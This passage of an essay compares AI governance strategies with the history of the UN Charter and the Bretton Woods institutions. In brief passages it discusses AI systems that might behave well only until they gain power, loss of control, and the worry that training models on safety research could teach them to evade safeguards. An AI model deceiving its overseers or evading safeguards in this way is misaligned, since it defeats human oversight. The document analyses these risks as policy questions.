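People who want institutions now can accept nearly all of this history and still reject the strategy of waiting for a crisis. If Bostrom is right that the first visible disaster could be the last, a treaty drafted in advance but held back until a disaster may come too late. Maas argues for getting AI governance right soon because "we may not have many future chances to do so". Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that warnings from the heads of technology companies already call for urgent legal work, before the predicted harm occurs.

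A crisis might also be survivable but come after the distribution of power has settled. The victors Ikenberry describes offered restraint because they needed other states to accept the new order. A government that controlled superintelligence might not need them, as MacAskill and Moorhouse warn, and could choose domination instead. Leicht also warns in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, though not as an argument for early treaties, that deploying human-level AI could itself damage the political conditions for sound policy, starting with the politics of labour. Governments might then be less able to act when an opportunity came.

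These are strong reasons to want early institutions, but they do not give a reluctant government a motive to sign. The crisis writers can reply that they are predicting how states behave, and that a prediction can be true even if its consequences are terrible. But their strategy works only if a serious but recoverable crisis comes first, while several powers still need one another. How likely that is depends mostly on the technology, and political history offers little guidance.

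The two camps want much of the same work. Both would write agreements in separable parts. Cass-Beggs and Clare's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a general convention with a protocol for each danger, which diplomats could negotiate now or keep ready for a crisis. Both camps also want experts and channels between governments in place early. An analysis of past disasters by the newsletter The Option Space finds that successful cooperation seems to depend on conditions that existed before the crisis.

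They disagree about how hard to press for adoption in the meantime, but even that difference has become less clear. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). That December, Alex Krasodomski, who co-wrote the Chatham House paper, went beyond preparation. In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), he urged Britain to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI, and added that it would need the support of the United States and China.

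## The case against designing for conditions nobody can foresee

Writers who want institutions now and writers who want drafts kept ready for a crisis both assume that somebody knows what the rules should be. A third group doubts this and thinks that governments with the will and time to act could still write the wrong rules, because the knowledge they need does not exist yet. This doubt comes mainly from arguments about planning made in the 1940s and 1950s.

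### Older arguments about planning

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that reformers should attack particular evils one at a time instead of rebuilding society to a blueprint. People learn from a reform by comparing its results with what they expected, but when everything changes at once, nobody can tell which measure caused which result. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he added that history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can predict scientifically what people will know later.

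The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the facts a central planner would need never exist in one place, because they consist of what millions of people know about their own circumstances. Prices let these people adjust to one another without anyone collecting the facts.

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom imagined an administrator who must make policy on inflation. The textbook method is to rank every relevant value, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and then rate every possible policy against them. Lindblom thought this was feasible only for very simple problems. He thought most decision makers instead compare a few options that differ slightly from existing policy.

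Popper's point about future knowledge applies most directly to AI, since the right terms for a treaty depend on what researchers have yet to discover. Hayek's argument applies less well, because it counts against a body that tries to direct AI development in detail, but not against general rules that states agree on beforehand. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he supported an international authority with narrow powers to stop states from harming one another.

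### Why usefulness today is weak evidence of foresight

Several post-war bodies still do useful work eighty years later, but this does not show that their founders foresaw enough. Paul Pierson gives the reason in *The Limits of Design* (2000), where he criticises the habit of explaining institutions by their effects, as if an institution must exist because of the good it now does.

Designing institutions for unforeseeable conditions is difficult for four reasons. First, an institution has many effects, and the one people value today may not be the one its designers wanted. Second, designers tend to have short horizons. Pierson (1994) argued in *The Path to European Integration* that governments' preoccupation with short-term concerns limits their control over how European institutions develop. Third, circumstances shift, so that a minor rule becomes important or an important one becomes useless.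 Fourth, later officials inherit rules they did not choose and use them for their own purposes.

Canada's founders, for example, wanted a strong central government in 1867, partly because they blamed the American Civil War on the power of the states. They left hospitals and schools to the provinces, which seemed harmless while governments spent little on either. In the twentieth century health and education became two of the largest things a government does, and the provinces became powerful. The founders had designed against a recent disaster and misjudged what governments would later do, so the decentralised federation that Canada became is a poor guide to what they intended.

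An institution may therefore be useful today because of its founders' foresight, luck, or decades of later repair. Surviving institutions are also a biased sample, because the useless ones have often closed and nobody counts them. Showing that founders looked ahead requires evidence from the time, such as their drafts and the options they rejected.

Pierson accepts that institutions can be explained by their effects, either where conditions were favourable when they were designed or where their environment encourages learning or competition. A badly run firm, for instance, may lose its customers to a better one. International bodies face much less of this pressure, since states dissatisfied with the Security Council have no rival council to join.

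### Policies for more than one future

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), applies the argument from ignorance to AI. The two Princeton computer scientists expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution did, but they think the change will take decades because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. Others expect a superintelligence that might escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will settle this disagreement, and they think a compromise would fail because a defence against one danger can worsen the other. One example is the conflict over whether to spread AI or restrict it. Restriction, they say, would leave a great many users relying on the same model and exposed to the same flaw.

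Governments lack a sound basis for weighing the two futures by their probabilities. A sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or an exact model, as in poker. Neither exists for AI risk, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore look for robust policies, which help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They put most weight on resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage it does.

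| Measures | Examples | Which future they suit |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the foundations of democracy | A free press, fair labour markets | Either |
| Building capacity | Technical experts in government, transparency rules, research on risks, international cooperation | Either |
| Direct defences | Early warning systems, duties to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers | Either |
| Spreading power | Openly released models, several competing regulators | Gradual change only; they might make a superintelligence harder to control |

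They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. They would also pursue the fourth, cautiously, while improving governments' readiness to change course. Pursuing the fourth is hard to reconcile with their own standard, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it.

A year later the same writers took up the deliberate misuse of AI in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They accept that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, since an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing harm. They still oppose strict limits on who may have powerful AI. Because rivals and open models catch up within months, the writers would rather use that time to strengthen hospitals, power grids and the screening of orders for biological materials.

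Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little to build resilience. It needs legislatures, agencies and many private bodies to act together, and the two men think the US federal government is bad at that. This weakens the case that the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, because governments already know how to do much of what Kapoor and Narayanan recommend and have not done it.

### How the view has moved

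The pair have kept their theory but become less comfortable with its implications. Narayanan's slides on the original paper summed up preparations for catastrophic risk as "We have work to do but we're on track". In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* made clear that they had never used "normal" to mean predictable. By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research.

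That November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation whose aims include measuring progress towards such self-improvement. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. But they now say that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change", and they call resilience the most neglected defence. This is a larger programme than "on track" suggested, and it brings them closer to those who want to build institutions early.

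### Institutions that learn

Caleb Watney, who leads public policy at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, takes catastrophic risk more seriously than they do but reaches a similar conclusion. The title of Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026) comes from a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann on surviving nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies. Von Neumann rejected both banning the technologies and abolishing war as solutions. He expected that new political forms would be needed but thought most first guesses about them would be wrong.

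Watney gives a recent example of experts reversing their advice. Two or three years earlier, AI safety researchers generally wanted models to train on safety research, so that the models would understand what people wanted from them. The emerging view is that models should not train on it, because it can teach them to evade the safeguards it describes. A treaty that had made the earlier advice compulsory would now require developers to do something many researchers consider dangerous.

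He would instead build institutions that take in new information, have the authority to act on it and keep mistakes fixable. One is a properly funded Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that assesses advanced models, with a budget of about $84 million a year. Others are independent auditors and a board to investigate AI accidents and near misses, like the US board that investigates transport accidents. He also suggests chartering two or three organisations to pursue the same mission in different ways, which would supply some of the competition that Pierson thought could make institutions work well without much initial foresight.

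The general idea is called radical optionality. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock assume that transformative AI could arrive within ten years and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. Bullock (2026) summarises their advice as avoiding over-regulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently later.

Watney only partly trusts small steps. Much like the crisis writers, he wants bills ready for sudden policy windows, and he says governments should be prepared within a couple of years to back measures that would seem radical today. He also warns that there may not be a decade for trial and error.

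### Where small steps fail

Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, separates Lindblom's critique of comprehensive planning from his case for small steps, and finds that the critique has held up well. The distinction is useful for AI because small steps may be the wrong remedy even if planners know too little. In a 1964 reply to Lindblom, the political scientist Yehezkel Dror argued that small steps work only when present policies are broadly satisfactory, the problems stay much the same, and the means of dealing with them do too. Transformative AI would probably break the last two conditions, and perhaps all three.

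Trial and error also works only if people survive the errors. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that small failures would come first. A robot that broke traffic laws because somebody had told it to fetch paperclips quickly would be shut down and redesigned long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. This is reassuring only if a system's behaviour in minor tasks predicts its behaviour in major ones, which it would not if the system behaved well only until it had acquired power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can handle by testing systems and examining their internals. If they are wrong, the first informative failure could be the kind Bostrom feared, which nobody would survive to learn from.

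They also call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. But the astronomers had seven years before the possible impact and had built their telescopes before anyone knew of YR4, so the example supports building institutions early more than it supports waiting.

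Feedback can also arrive too late if AI advances as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. In November 2026 Hashim, Irwin and Ford, in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, reported fears that recursive self-improvement could come as soon as the following summer, though they thought it was too early to give up on policy. The essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first but not stay that way, although it allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct.

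Small steps can also be hard to reverse. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, points out that even minor events can have large consequences. If each department of a hospital adopts the same AI system, the hospital may be unable to work without it after a few years, even though each decision was modest. Collingridge worried about this kind of entrenchment, and it can happen while governments are still deliberately keeping their options open.

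### Preparing to learn is also design

Learning from accidents requires some design in advance, so sceptics go too far when they present it as an alternative. If an accident board gets the legal power to demand records only after an accident, the records may already be gone. Somebody also has to decide what counts as an accident, who sits on the board and who sees its findings. These choices do require less foresight than a list of forbidden capabilities, because the designers need to expect accidents but don't need to know which kind.

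*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill on the grounds that policy "must be based on empirical evidence and science". But evidence may be missing because no rule requires anyone to collect it. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this point and want governments to adopt "evidence-seeking policies". Winter and Bullock add that if governments wait until the risks are unmistakable to build capacity, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

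Most of these proposals are for national governments, especially that of the United States. An American testing centre could learn a great deal about American models and still have no right to enter a Chinese data centre. Governments would have to agree beforehand on who may inspect such sites, what inspectors may look at and who receives the results. Such an agreement requires few predictions about what AI will be able to do, and the obstacle is that states are unwilling to let inspectors in.

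## Did the founders of the United Nations plan for the past?

The United Nations is a good test of how far ahead the founders of the 1940s looked, because many of their drafts survive, along with options they rejected. In a note published by the research organisation Forethought, Van der Merwe and Hadshar studied the UN Charter to learn how states might one day agree on rules for advanced AI. They describe the note as rough and based on 20 hours of work. The original documents show that it is wrong on at least one important point.

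### From the Covenant to the Charter

The League of Nations worked under a treaty of 1919 called the Covenant. The planners of the 1940s rewrote it most heavily on these points:

| | Covenant, 1919 | Charter, 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | All members present had to agree, with some exceptions (Article 5) | On matters of substance, seven of the Security Council's eleven members had to agree, including all five permanent ones (Article 27) |
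| Force of decisions | The Council could advise on resisting aggression and recommend what troops each state should send (Articles 10 and 16) | Members must carry out the Security Council's decisions (Article 25) |
| Great powers | Permanent seats for the main victors of the First World War (Article 4) | Permanent seats, each with a veto, for China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States (Articles 23 and 27) |
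| Armed force | No forces at the League's disposal | Members promise forces, and a Military Staff Committee directs them (Articles 43 and 47) |

The League of Nations' unanimity rule gave nearly every member a veto. In *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, James (2024) counts up to 15 members with a veto in the Council and 58 in the Assembly. When Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and China asked the League for help, Japan vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion and then left the League.

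Reducing the vetoes to five stopped smaller states from blocking action, but it would not have solved the problem of Manchuria, because Japan had a permanent seat on the League's Council. A permanent member of the Security Council that invades a neighbour can still veto action against itself, as Russia did over Ukraine in 2022. The League of Nations Covenant was stricter in one respect, because Article 15 discounted the votes of the states involved when the League's Council voted on a report about their dispute. The United Nations Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Security Council is trying to settle it peacefully.

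The UN's founders gave the Security Council the power to bind members because of how the League of Nations had responded to Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935. The League recommended sanctions but called for no military action. The Security Council can decide that a threat to peace exists, order every member to cut off trade, and authorise the use of force.

On its own, such a power would have alarmed the American senators who had kept the United States out of the League. Article 10 of the Covenant committed members to preserve one another's territory against attack, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge warned that it would take away Congress's power to declare war. The treaty won a majority in the Senate but not the necessary two-thirds. The Charter has no such standing guarantee. The Security Council considers each case separately, and the United States can veto any action. Lodge's grandson,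 also a politician, said the older man would have approved.

The League of Nations also had permanent seats, but the one meant for the United States stayed empty. League sanctions meant little to an aggressor that could still trade with the world's largest economy. The Soviet Union joined, but the League expelled it for attacking Finland, and Stalin later cited the expulsion to justify a broad veto. That veto now lets permanent members block their own expulsion from the United Nations, since the General Assembly can expel a state only if the Security Council recommends it.

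The Charter's most ambitious provisions were a response to the League's lack of troops. Members were to negotiate agreements "as soon as possible" on the forces each would supply, and to keep air force units ready for immediate use. The chiefs of staff of the five permanent members would plan operations together.

### Six years of drafting

The State Department set up an advisory committee on post-war problems in December 1939, according to the United Nations' *Preparatory Years*. Leo Pasvolsky, the official who led the planning, did little on an international organisation until early 1942, when a special subcommittee took up the subject. The subcommittee met 45 times in nine months, reviewed earlier attempts at international cooperation and sent President Roosevelt a preliminary draft in March 1943.

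The planners had not yet settled on a second League. Sumner Welles, the under secretary of state, wanted to give much of the authority to regional blocs, while Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, preferred a single central organisation. After Welles had to resign in August 1943, Pasvolsky's drafts followed Hull. Welles's departure therefore helped to keep the new body close to the League.

The basic structure was in place by 29 December 1943, when Hull sent Roosevelt a plan for a small executive council, a general assembly, a court and agencies for economic and social work. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Roosevelt* shows that the plan left open whether the great powers would have a veto, although Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that it already gave them one. For decisions on the use of force, the plan offered a choice between unanimity among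 the great powers and a three-fourths vote of them. Under some versions of the second option, a great power that voted against military action would not have had to take part but could not have obstructed it. The plan also barred any state from voting on a dispute in which it was directly involved.

American, British, Soviet and Chinese diplomats worked on the design of the United Nations at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, from August to October 1944. They accepted a veto in principle, but the Soviet delegates refused to give it up in disputes involving their own country. The proposals were published with the voting rule still under consideration. James shows that American leaders also saw advantages in the Soviet position, though historians often present the dispute as American resistance to a Soviet demand. In January 1945, for example, Roosevelt worried about what would happen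 if the Security Council took up a quarrel between the United States and Mexico and the Americans had no vote.

Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin reached a compromise at Yalta in February. A great power would abstain from voting when the Council tried to peacefully settle a dispute it was party to, but it could veto sanctions or force against itself.

When delegates from fifty countries met in San Francisco on 25 April 1945, little of the structure was open to change, but they proposed hundreds of amendments. Herbert Evatt of Australia accepted a veto over military action, since the great powers would do most of the fighting, but objected to "a veto on a talking match". On 1 June the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, insisted that a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute. An American envoy took the matter to Stalin, who called it insignificant and gave way. The smaller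 states won no such concession on the veto over action. Senator Tom Connally, one of the American delegates, tore up a copy of the draft charter to show them that defeating the veto would destroy the charter, and a committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

James concludes that the number of vetoes could easily have been different. France at first signalled that it would not take a permanent seat, Roosevelt had considered one for Brazil, and only the American, British and Soviet vetoes were indispensable. Van der Merwe and Hadshar agree about France, though they think some form of veto was close to inevitable. The number matters because states have never managed to change the list of five permanent members.

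### Why the planners looked back

The planners used the League as their main evidence partly because everyone had seen it fail. Roosevelt had objected to the League's unanimity rule as early as 1923, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Creation of the United Nations*, and events in the 1930s seemed to confirm his objection. Truman, who became president when Roosevelt died in April 1945, told the Senate that "the lessons of that experience have been written into this document".

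The planners could agree more easily on the faults of the defunct League of Nations than on a forecast, because criticising the League offended no one whose consent they needed. Some forecasts would have been impossible to negotiate over. An American planner who expected conflict with the Soviet Union, for example, could hardly have written that expectation into a treaty that needed a Soviet signature.

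The Charter also had to satisfy the Senate. Woodrow Wilson had largely excluded it from the negotiations over the League, and Roosevelt was determined not to repeat the mistake. The State Department showed members of Congress a draft in 1943, both houses passed resolutions in favour of an international organisation, and Roosevelt put prominent Republicans in the American delegation. The department also sent a pamphlet containing the Dumbarton Oaks proposals to more than 1.25 million people. The Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2 in July 1945. Truman later wrote that "without such a veto no arrangement would have passed the Senate", so the veto, one of the Charter's most criticised features, was also a condition of American membership.

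The founding members were also a wartime coalition. Their alliance was called the "United Nations" before the organisation was, and the hosts invited only states that had declared war on Germany and Japan by March 1945. Articles 53 and 107 of the Charter allow action against an "enemy state" of the Second World War without the Security Council's permission.

Those clauses are still in the Charter, although the General Assembly recognised them as obsolete in 1995 and members later resolved by consensus to delete them. The Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN pointed this out in May 2026, after Russia had raised Article 107. CGTN (2025) reported that the Chinese embassy in Tokyo also cited the clauses in November 2025, during a dispute over Taiwan and Japanese arms exports. Their continued use in diplomatic disputes is probably the clearest case of rules written for the last war outliving their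 purpose.

The planners did look ahead on one practical matter. They expected governments to lose interest in world affairs once the fighting stopped and their own cities needed rebuilding, so they held the conference during the war. In Kingdon's terms, they foresaw that the policy window would close.

### The bomb and the end of empire

Delegates signed the Charter on 26 June 1945. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July, and the Charter came into force on 24 October, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. John Foster Dulles, who had advised the American delegation and later became secretary of state, said in 1953 that none of the delegates had known about the bomb. He described the document as "a pre-atomic-age charter" that was obsolete before it took effect. He was confident that the delegates would have made the provisions on disarmament "far more emphatic and realistic" if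 they had known.

Dulles was describing a lack of information more than a lack of imagination. Some American officials knew about the bomb programme. Truman learned of it the day before the conference opened, and Responsible Statecraft's *'A tragic illusion'* (2020) recounts that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, advised him to postpone the meeting until they understood what the weapon meant. Truman went ahead. The people drafting rules on armaments therefore did not know the most important fact about future armaments, because their hosts were keeping it secret.

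Knowing about the atomic bomb might not have led to a much better Charter. Dulles had a reason to stress the Charter's age, because he had been calling for a review conference since at least 1950. Governments that knew about the bomb tried to agree on international control of atomic energy at the UN in 1946 and failed. Stronger disarmament language in the Charter would not have removed the distrust between the United States and the Soviet Union, though it might have given the negotiators something to build on.

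The end of the European empires mattered more to the organisation's daily work. The UN began with 51 members and now has 193, many of them former colonies. States have since enlarged the Security Council, but it now seats only about one in thirteen members at a time, down from more than a fifth in 1945. Anyone in San Francisco could have seen without secret information that colonial rule might end, but the planners avoided preparing for a future that some of the most powerful governments did not want. Churchill did not want international supervision to apply automatically to British colonies, and the Charter's trusteeship system covered only territories the League had supervised, territories taken from the defeated powers, and any that a colonial power chose to hand over.

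### The bet on great-power unity

Hull's plan of December 1943 is the best evidence that the planners also looked ahead. It states that the whole design rests on "two central assumptions". The first was that the four great powers would consider themselves "morally bound not to go to war against each other" and would cooperate to keep the peace. The second was that each would maintain enough forces to stop aggression and be willing to use them.

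These were predictions about the post-war world, and the founders could not have drawn them from the League's record. They were perhaps not very imaginative, as they mostly assumed that the wartime alliance would continue. But the Charter's military provisions depended on them, and they soon proved wrong. Governments never concluded the agreements that were to provide the Security Council with troops. Van der Merwe and Hadshar describe the Military Staff Committee as effectively defunct by 1948 because of the Cold War. The part of the Charter that failed most completely therefore depended on a forecast, even though it was meant to correct a fault of the League.

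The veto protected the organisation when that forecast failed. The Security Council could not order its members into a war against one of the great powers, so disagreement led to paralysis rather than war. The veto also gave those powers a reason to stay. Some of the founders seem to have wanted it as protection in future disputes. The Soviet Union could expect to be outnumbered in the Security Council, and James thinks this explains why it fought so hard for a veto in its own disputes. Roosevelt was also preparing for future quarrels when he worried about Mexico.

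Other people foresaw the problem with the veto. Welles said in 1943 that no power should be able to veto action against its own aggression. The smaller states made much the same argument in San Francisco but could not make the great powers accept a different rule. The Nation's *San Francisco Conference*, a 1945 commentary subtitled "The Second League", found "no shifting of power away from its present possessors".

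Peacekeeping, by contrast, was unplanned, and no article of the Charter mentions it. The planners had wanted a force that could defeat an aggressor, but James notes that the UN has mostly used troops to watch over ceasefires that the warring sides had already accepted. Peacekeeping therefore doesn't require the great powers to agree to fight anyone, though it usually depends on the consent of the parties to the conflict. Responsible Statecraft counts 71 such missions by 2020. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the UN's security work has succeeded best in smaller conflicts, where the permanent members have little at stake or the parties want help.

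This does little to show that the founders had foresight, but it is good evidence that a general text can leave room for later invention. The Charter lets the Security Council and the General Assembly create whatever subsidiary bodies they think necessary. An institution with a narrower list of permitted activities might have had nothing useful to do once its main plan failed.

### Five amendments in eighty years

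The founders expected the Charter to need changing. Truman told the closing session in San Francisco that the Charter would be "expanded and improved as time goes on". Article 109 provided for the General Assembly to consider a review conference within ten years, but no such conference has ever been held.

An amendment to the UN Charter needs the votes of two-thirds of the members and ratification by two-thirds, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Hull's plan had been more flexible. It gave the great powers seats of "indeterminate tenure", and the assembly could have changed who held them by a two-thirds vote if all the existing holders agreed. Each great power would still have had a veto, but the change would not have needed dozens of national ratifications.

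States have made five amendments, and every one concerned numbers:

| In force | Change |
|---|---|
| 1965 | Security Council enlarged from eleven members to fifteen |
| 1965 | Votes needed for a Security Council decision raised from seven to nine |
| 1965 | Economic and Social Council enlarged from eighteen members to twenty-seven |
| 1968 | Votes needed in the Security Council to call a review conference raised from seven to nine |
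| 1973 | Economic and Social Council enlarged again, to fifty-four members |

None of the amendments to the UN Charter affected the veto or the permanent seats. The larger changes came through interpretation. Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, and states came to read this as requiring only that none of them vote against a resolution. The Security Council could therefore pass resolutions on the Korean War in the summer of 1950, while the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. The General Assembly gave itself a way to bypass the veto with the Uniting for Peace resolution, which allows it to recommend economic or military action when the Security Council is deadlocked. The People's Republic of China took over China's seat in 1971, and Russia later took the Soviet Union's, both without an amendment.

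Interpreting the UN Charter can change a good deal, but it cannot create a new permanent seat on the Security Council. In September 2026, Brazil, Germany, India and Japan complained about eighteen years of talks without reform, according to Open Magazine's *18 Years of Talks, No Reform* (2026). At the General Assembly that month, African leaders demanded permanent seats, according to ABC News' *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* (2026).

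Almost everyone says the present membership is out of date, but governments want incompatible remedies. India told the General Assembly that permanent members without a veto would be second-class, according to the Daily Pioneer's *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be “second-class”* (2026). China wants more seats for developing countries, but it said in October 2026 that starting negotiations on a text or setting deadlines would only deepen the disagreements, according to the Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026). A year earlier, its ambassador declared Japan unfit for a permanent seat, according to Adnkronos' *China Raps Japan at U.N. over Takaichi’s Taiwan Remarks* (2025). Any amendment needs China's consent, so China could keep Japan out on its own.

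### Backward planning or great-power conflict?

"Built backwards" is a largely accurate description of how the planners chose their rules. They started with the League's structure and changed the voting rule, how binding decisions were and the military provisions to correct its faults. But the description does not fit the assumption behind those rules, that the victors would keep working together.

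Looking backwards did not cause the worst failures either. The Security Council could not enforce peace during the Cold War because the United States and the Soviet Union were on opposite sides of most serious disputes. A planner who had predicted this in 1943 could have left out the Military Staff Committee, or put more effort into mediation and observing ceasefires. That might have avoided some wasted work and brought peacekeeping forward by a few years, but it would not have given the Security Council the power to restrain either country.

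Gladwyn Jebb, Pasvolsky's British counterpart, had drawn a similar lesson from the League. He thought its rules were about as good as people could devise, and that it failed because the great powers disagreed on essential things. Until they agreed, he said, "no international machine however perfect will ever work". If Jebb was right, people who design with the past in mind risk repairing the rules of an institution that failed for some other reason. The new voting rule removed dozens of vetoes but did nothing about aggression by a great power.

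Backward-looking design is more to blame for the Security Council's membership. The planners gave permanent seats to the leading members of a victorious alliance and named them in the Charter, with no rule for reassigning the seats as power shifted. They could have written such a rule without predicting which countries would rise. The five might have refused it, since each could one day have lost its seat. But in 1945 France was still unsure whether it wanted a seat, and the rule would have been easier to negotiate then than it has been since.

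## Did the post-war plans for money, trade and air travel look backwards?

Harry Dexter White, the US Treasury official who drafted the American plan for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), also treated the League of Nations as a warning. In his introduction to the plan, which survives with Goldenweiser's *Conference on International Stabilisation Fund and Bank* (1942), he blamed the lack of an effective League for two wars and predicted that a lack of economic cooperation would lead to another. But White was also planning for post-war monetary problems, though he admitted it was "yet too soon to know the precise form" they would take. He wanted governments to start anyway, because turning a proposal into a working agency might take a year.

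The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote the British plan. According to the Bank of England's history of the war years, the people who drafted the two plans had the 1920s in mind and did not intend to repeat them.

### The monetary rules and the faults they corrected

Before 1914 most important currencies had a fixed value in gold. A country that paid out more abroad than it earned had to bring down its wages and prices, sometimes by 25 per cent or more in a couple of years. Frieden (2019) explains in *The Political Economy of the Bretton Woods Agreements* that governments could impose these cuts because firms were small, few workers belonged to unions, and the people who suffered most had little political influence. By the 1920s large firms, unions and mass voting had changed these conditions, but governments still tried to restore the old system, which collapsed in the Depression. The post-war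 planners studied this history, and one lesson in it was that restoring an old system can fail when conditions have changed.

The post-war monetary plan fixed exchange rates but allowed them to be adjusted. Under the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945), each member set a value for its currency in gold or US dollars and kept everyday exchange rates within 1 per cent of it. A member could change that value only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", and only after consulting the Fund. The Fund had to accept changes of up to 10 per cent from the original value. It could refuse larger ones, but not because of a member's social policies. A government could therefore devalue instead of forcing down wages. The need for approval would discourage a repeat of the competitive devaluations of the 1930s, when countries cheapened their currencies to win trade from one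 another.

IMF credit gave countries time to adjust. Each member usually paid up to a quarter of its quota in gold and the rest in its own currency. It could then buy foreign currency from the Fund with more of its own. A country with a quota of $100 million that had paid a quarter in gold could normally buy $25 million of foreign currency a year, up to a total of $125 million. The Fund's charges rose the longer a country took to repay.

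The Articles also let governments control "hot money", which investors move quickly between countries in search of safety or profit. The historian Harold James writes in *Moving to Complexity* (2024) that the planners blamed such movements for the Depression. Members could restrict capital flows permanently, but they eventually had to free payments for trade, which governments had severely limited through currency restrictions in the 1930s. No member could use the Fund's money to meet "a large or sustained outflow of capital", and the Fund could ask a member to impose controls instead.

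### Keynes, White and who has to adjust

A country that runs a persistent deficit eventually runs out of foreign currency, but a country in surplus can keep accumulating it. The pressure to change therefore falls on the debtor. Keynes (1942), in *Proposals for an International Clearing Union*, wanted creditors to share that pressure.

| | Keynes's clearing union | White's fund |
|---|---|---|
| Source of credit | Overdrafts in bancor, a new currency that central banks would use to settle accounts with one another | Gold and national currencies that members paid in |
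| Most that a creditor might have to lend | The total of all other members' overdrafts | Mainly the currency it had paid in |
| Pressure on deficit countries | Charges on large debts; the board could require devaluation or capital controls | Charges and limits on borrowing; the Fund could cut a member off |
| Pressure on surplus countries | Charges on large credits; compulsory talks about remedies | If the Fund declared a currency scarce, other members could restrict dealings in it |

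Under Keynes's plan, a country would pay 1 per cent a year on any balance above a quarter of its quota, whether in credit or in debt, and a further 1 per cent on anything above half. A country with a large surplus would also have to discuss raising demand at home, increasing the value of its currency, cutting tariffs or lending abroad, though it would make the final decision. The Spectator (1944) called the charge on creditors the "revolutionary feature" of the plan.

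The Americans refused. Mikesell (1994), an economist who worked under White, records the worst case they imagined in his memoir, *The Bretton Woods Debates*. Quotas equal to three-quarters of pre-war trade would total about $38 billion. If the American quota was $8 billion, the other members could together borrow $30 billion, all of it in effect from the United States. White had suggested a fund of $5 billion. Critics of this reasoning replied that other countries would have surpluses too, and that the union could restrain heavy borrowers, but the idea was foreign to Congress and American bankers.

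Frieden points out that the United States expected to be a lender and Britain a borrower, so each government argued with a good idea of which rules would suit it. The forecast held for the first years after the war, but by the late 1960s the United States had large payments deficits and might have welcomed a rule that put pressure on creditors. Because the governments could foresee their positions ten years ahead, but not twenty-five, they found it harder to agree on a more balanced rule.

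### A world the Fund did not fit

White had given the Soviet Union, as one of the four main Allies, a permanent seat on the Fund's board. The Soviet government sent delegates to Bretton Woods but never ratified the agreement.

Europe also needed far more money than the Fund could lend. The United States supplied it directly, without the Fund, through the Marshall Plan. This aid came to $13 billion, mostly in grants, according to Ritschl's *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951*. Hansard (1948) records that in April 1948 a member of parliament asked whether the British government agreed that countries receiving Marshall aid should have no access to the Fund. A minister said it did not, and that the Fund's resolution was "not a definite decision to stop drawings". Two months earlier, Knorr's *The Bretton Woods Institutions in Transition* (1948) had warned that unforeseen circumstances might force "either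 drastic revision or failure".

Mikesell writes that in 1942 nobody knew how large Europe's needs would be, but that by 1944 government officials realised the new bodies could not meet them. The conference went ahead anyway, with a long-term design that offered little in the short term.

Most European currencies did not become freely convertible for trade until the end of 1958. Until then, European countries cleared debts among themselves through a payments union set up in 1950, which met a need that Keynes's plan would have covered. The Fund declined to manage the union, under pressure from the US Treasury. Mikesell judges that the Fund was "largely irrelevant" for its first fifteen years. Alliance Sud (2024), reviewing a history by Martin Daunton, reports that the monetary system worked as its designers had intended only from 1958 to 1968. Historians disagree about when the system existed.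 The Carnegie Endowment cites one early study that considered it defunct by 1949 and a leading scholar who thinks it began in the late 1950s.

### How private capital undid the design

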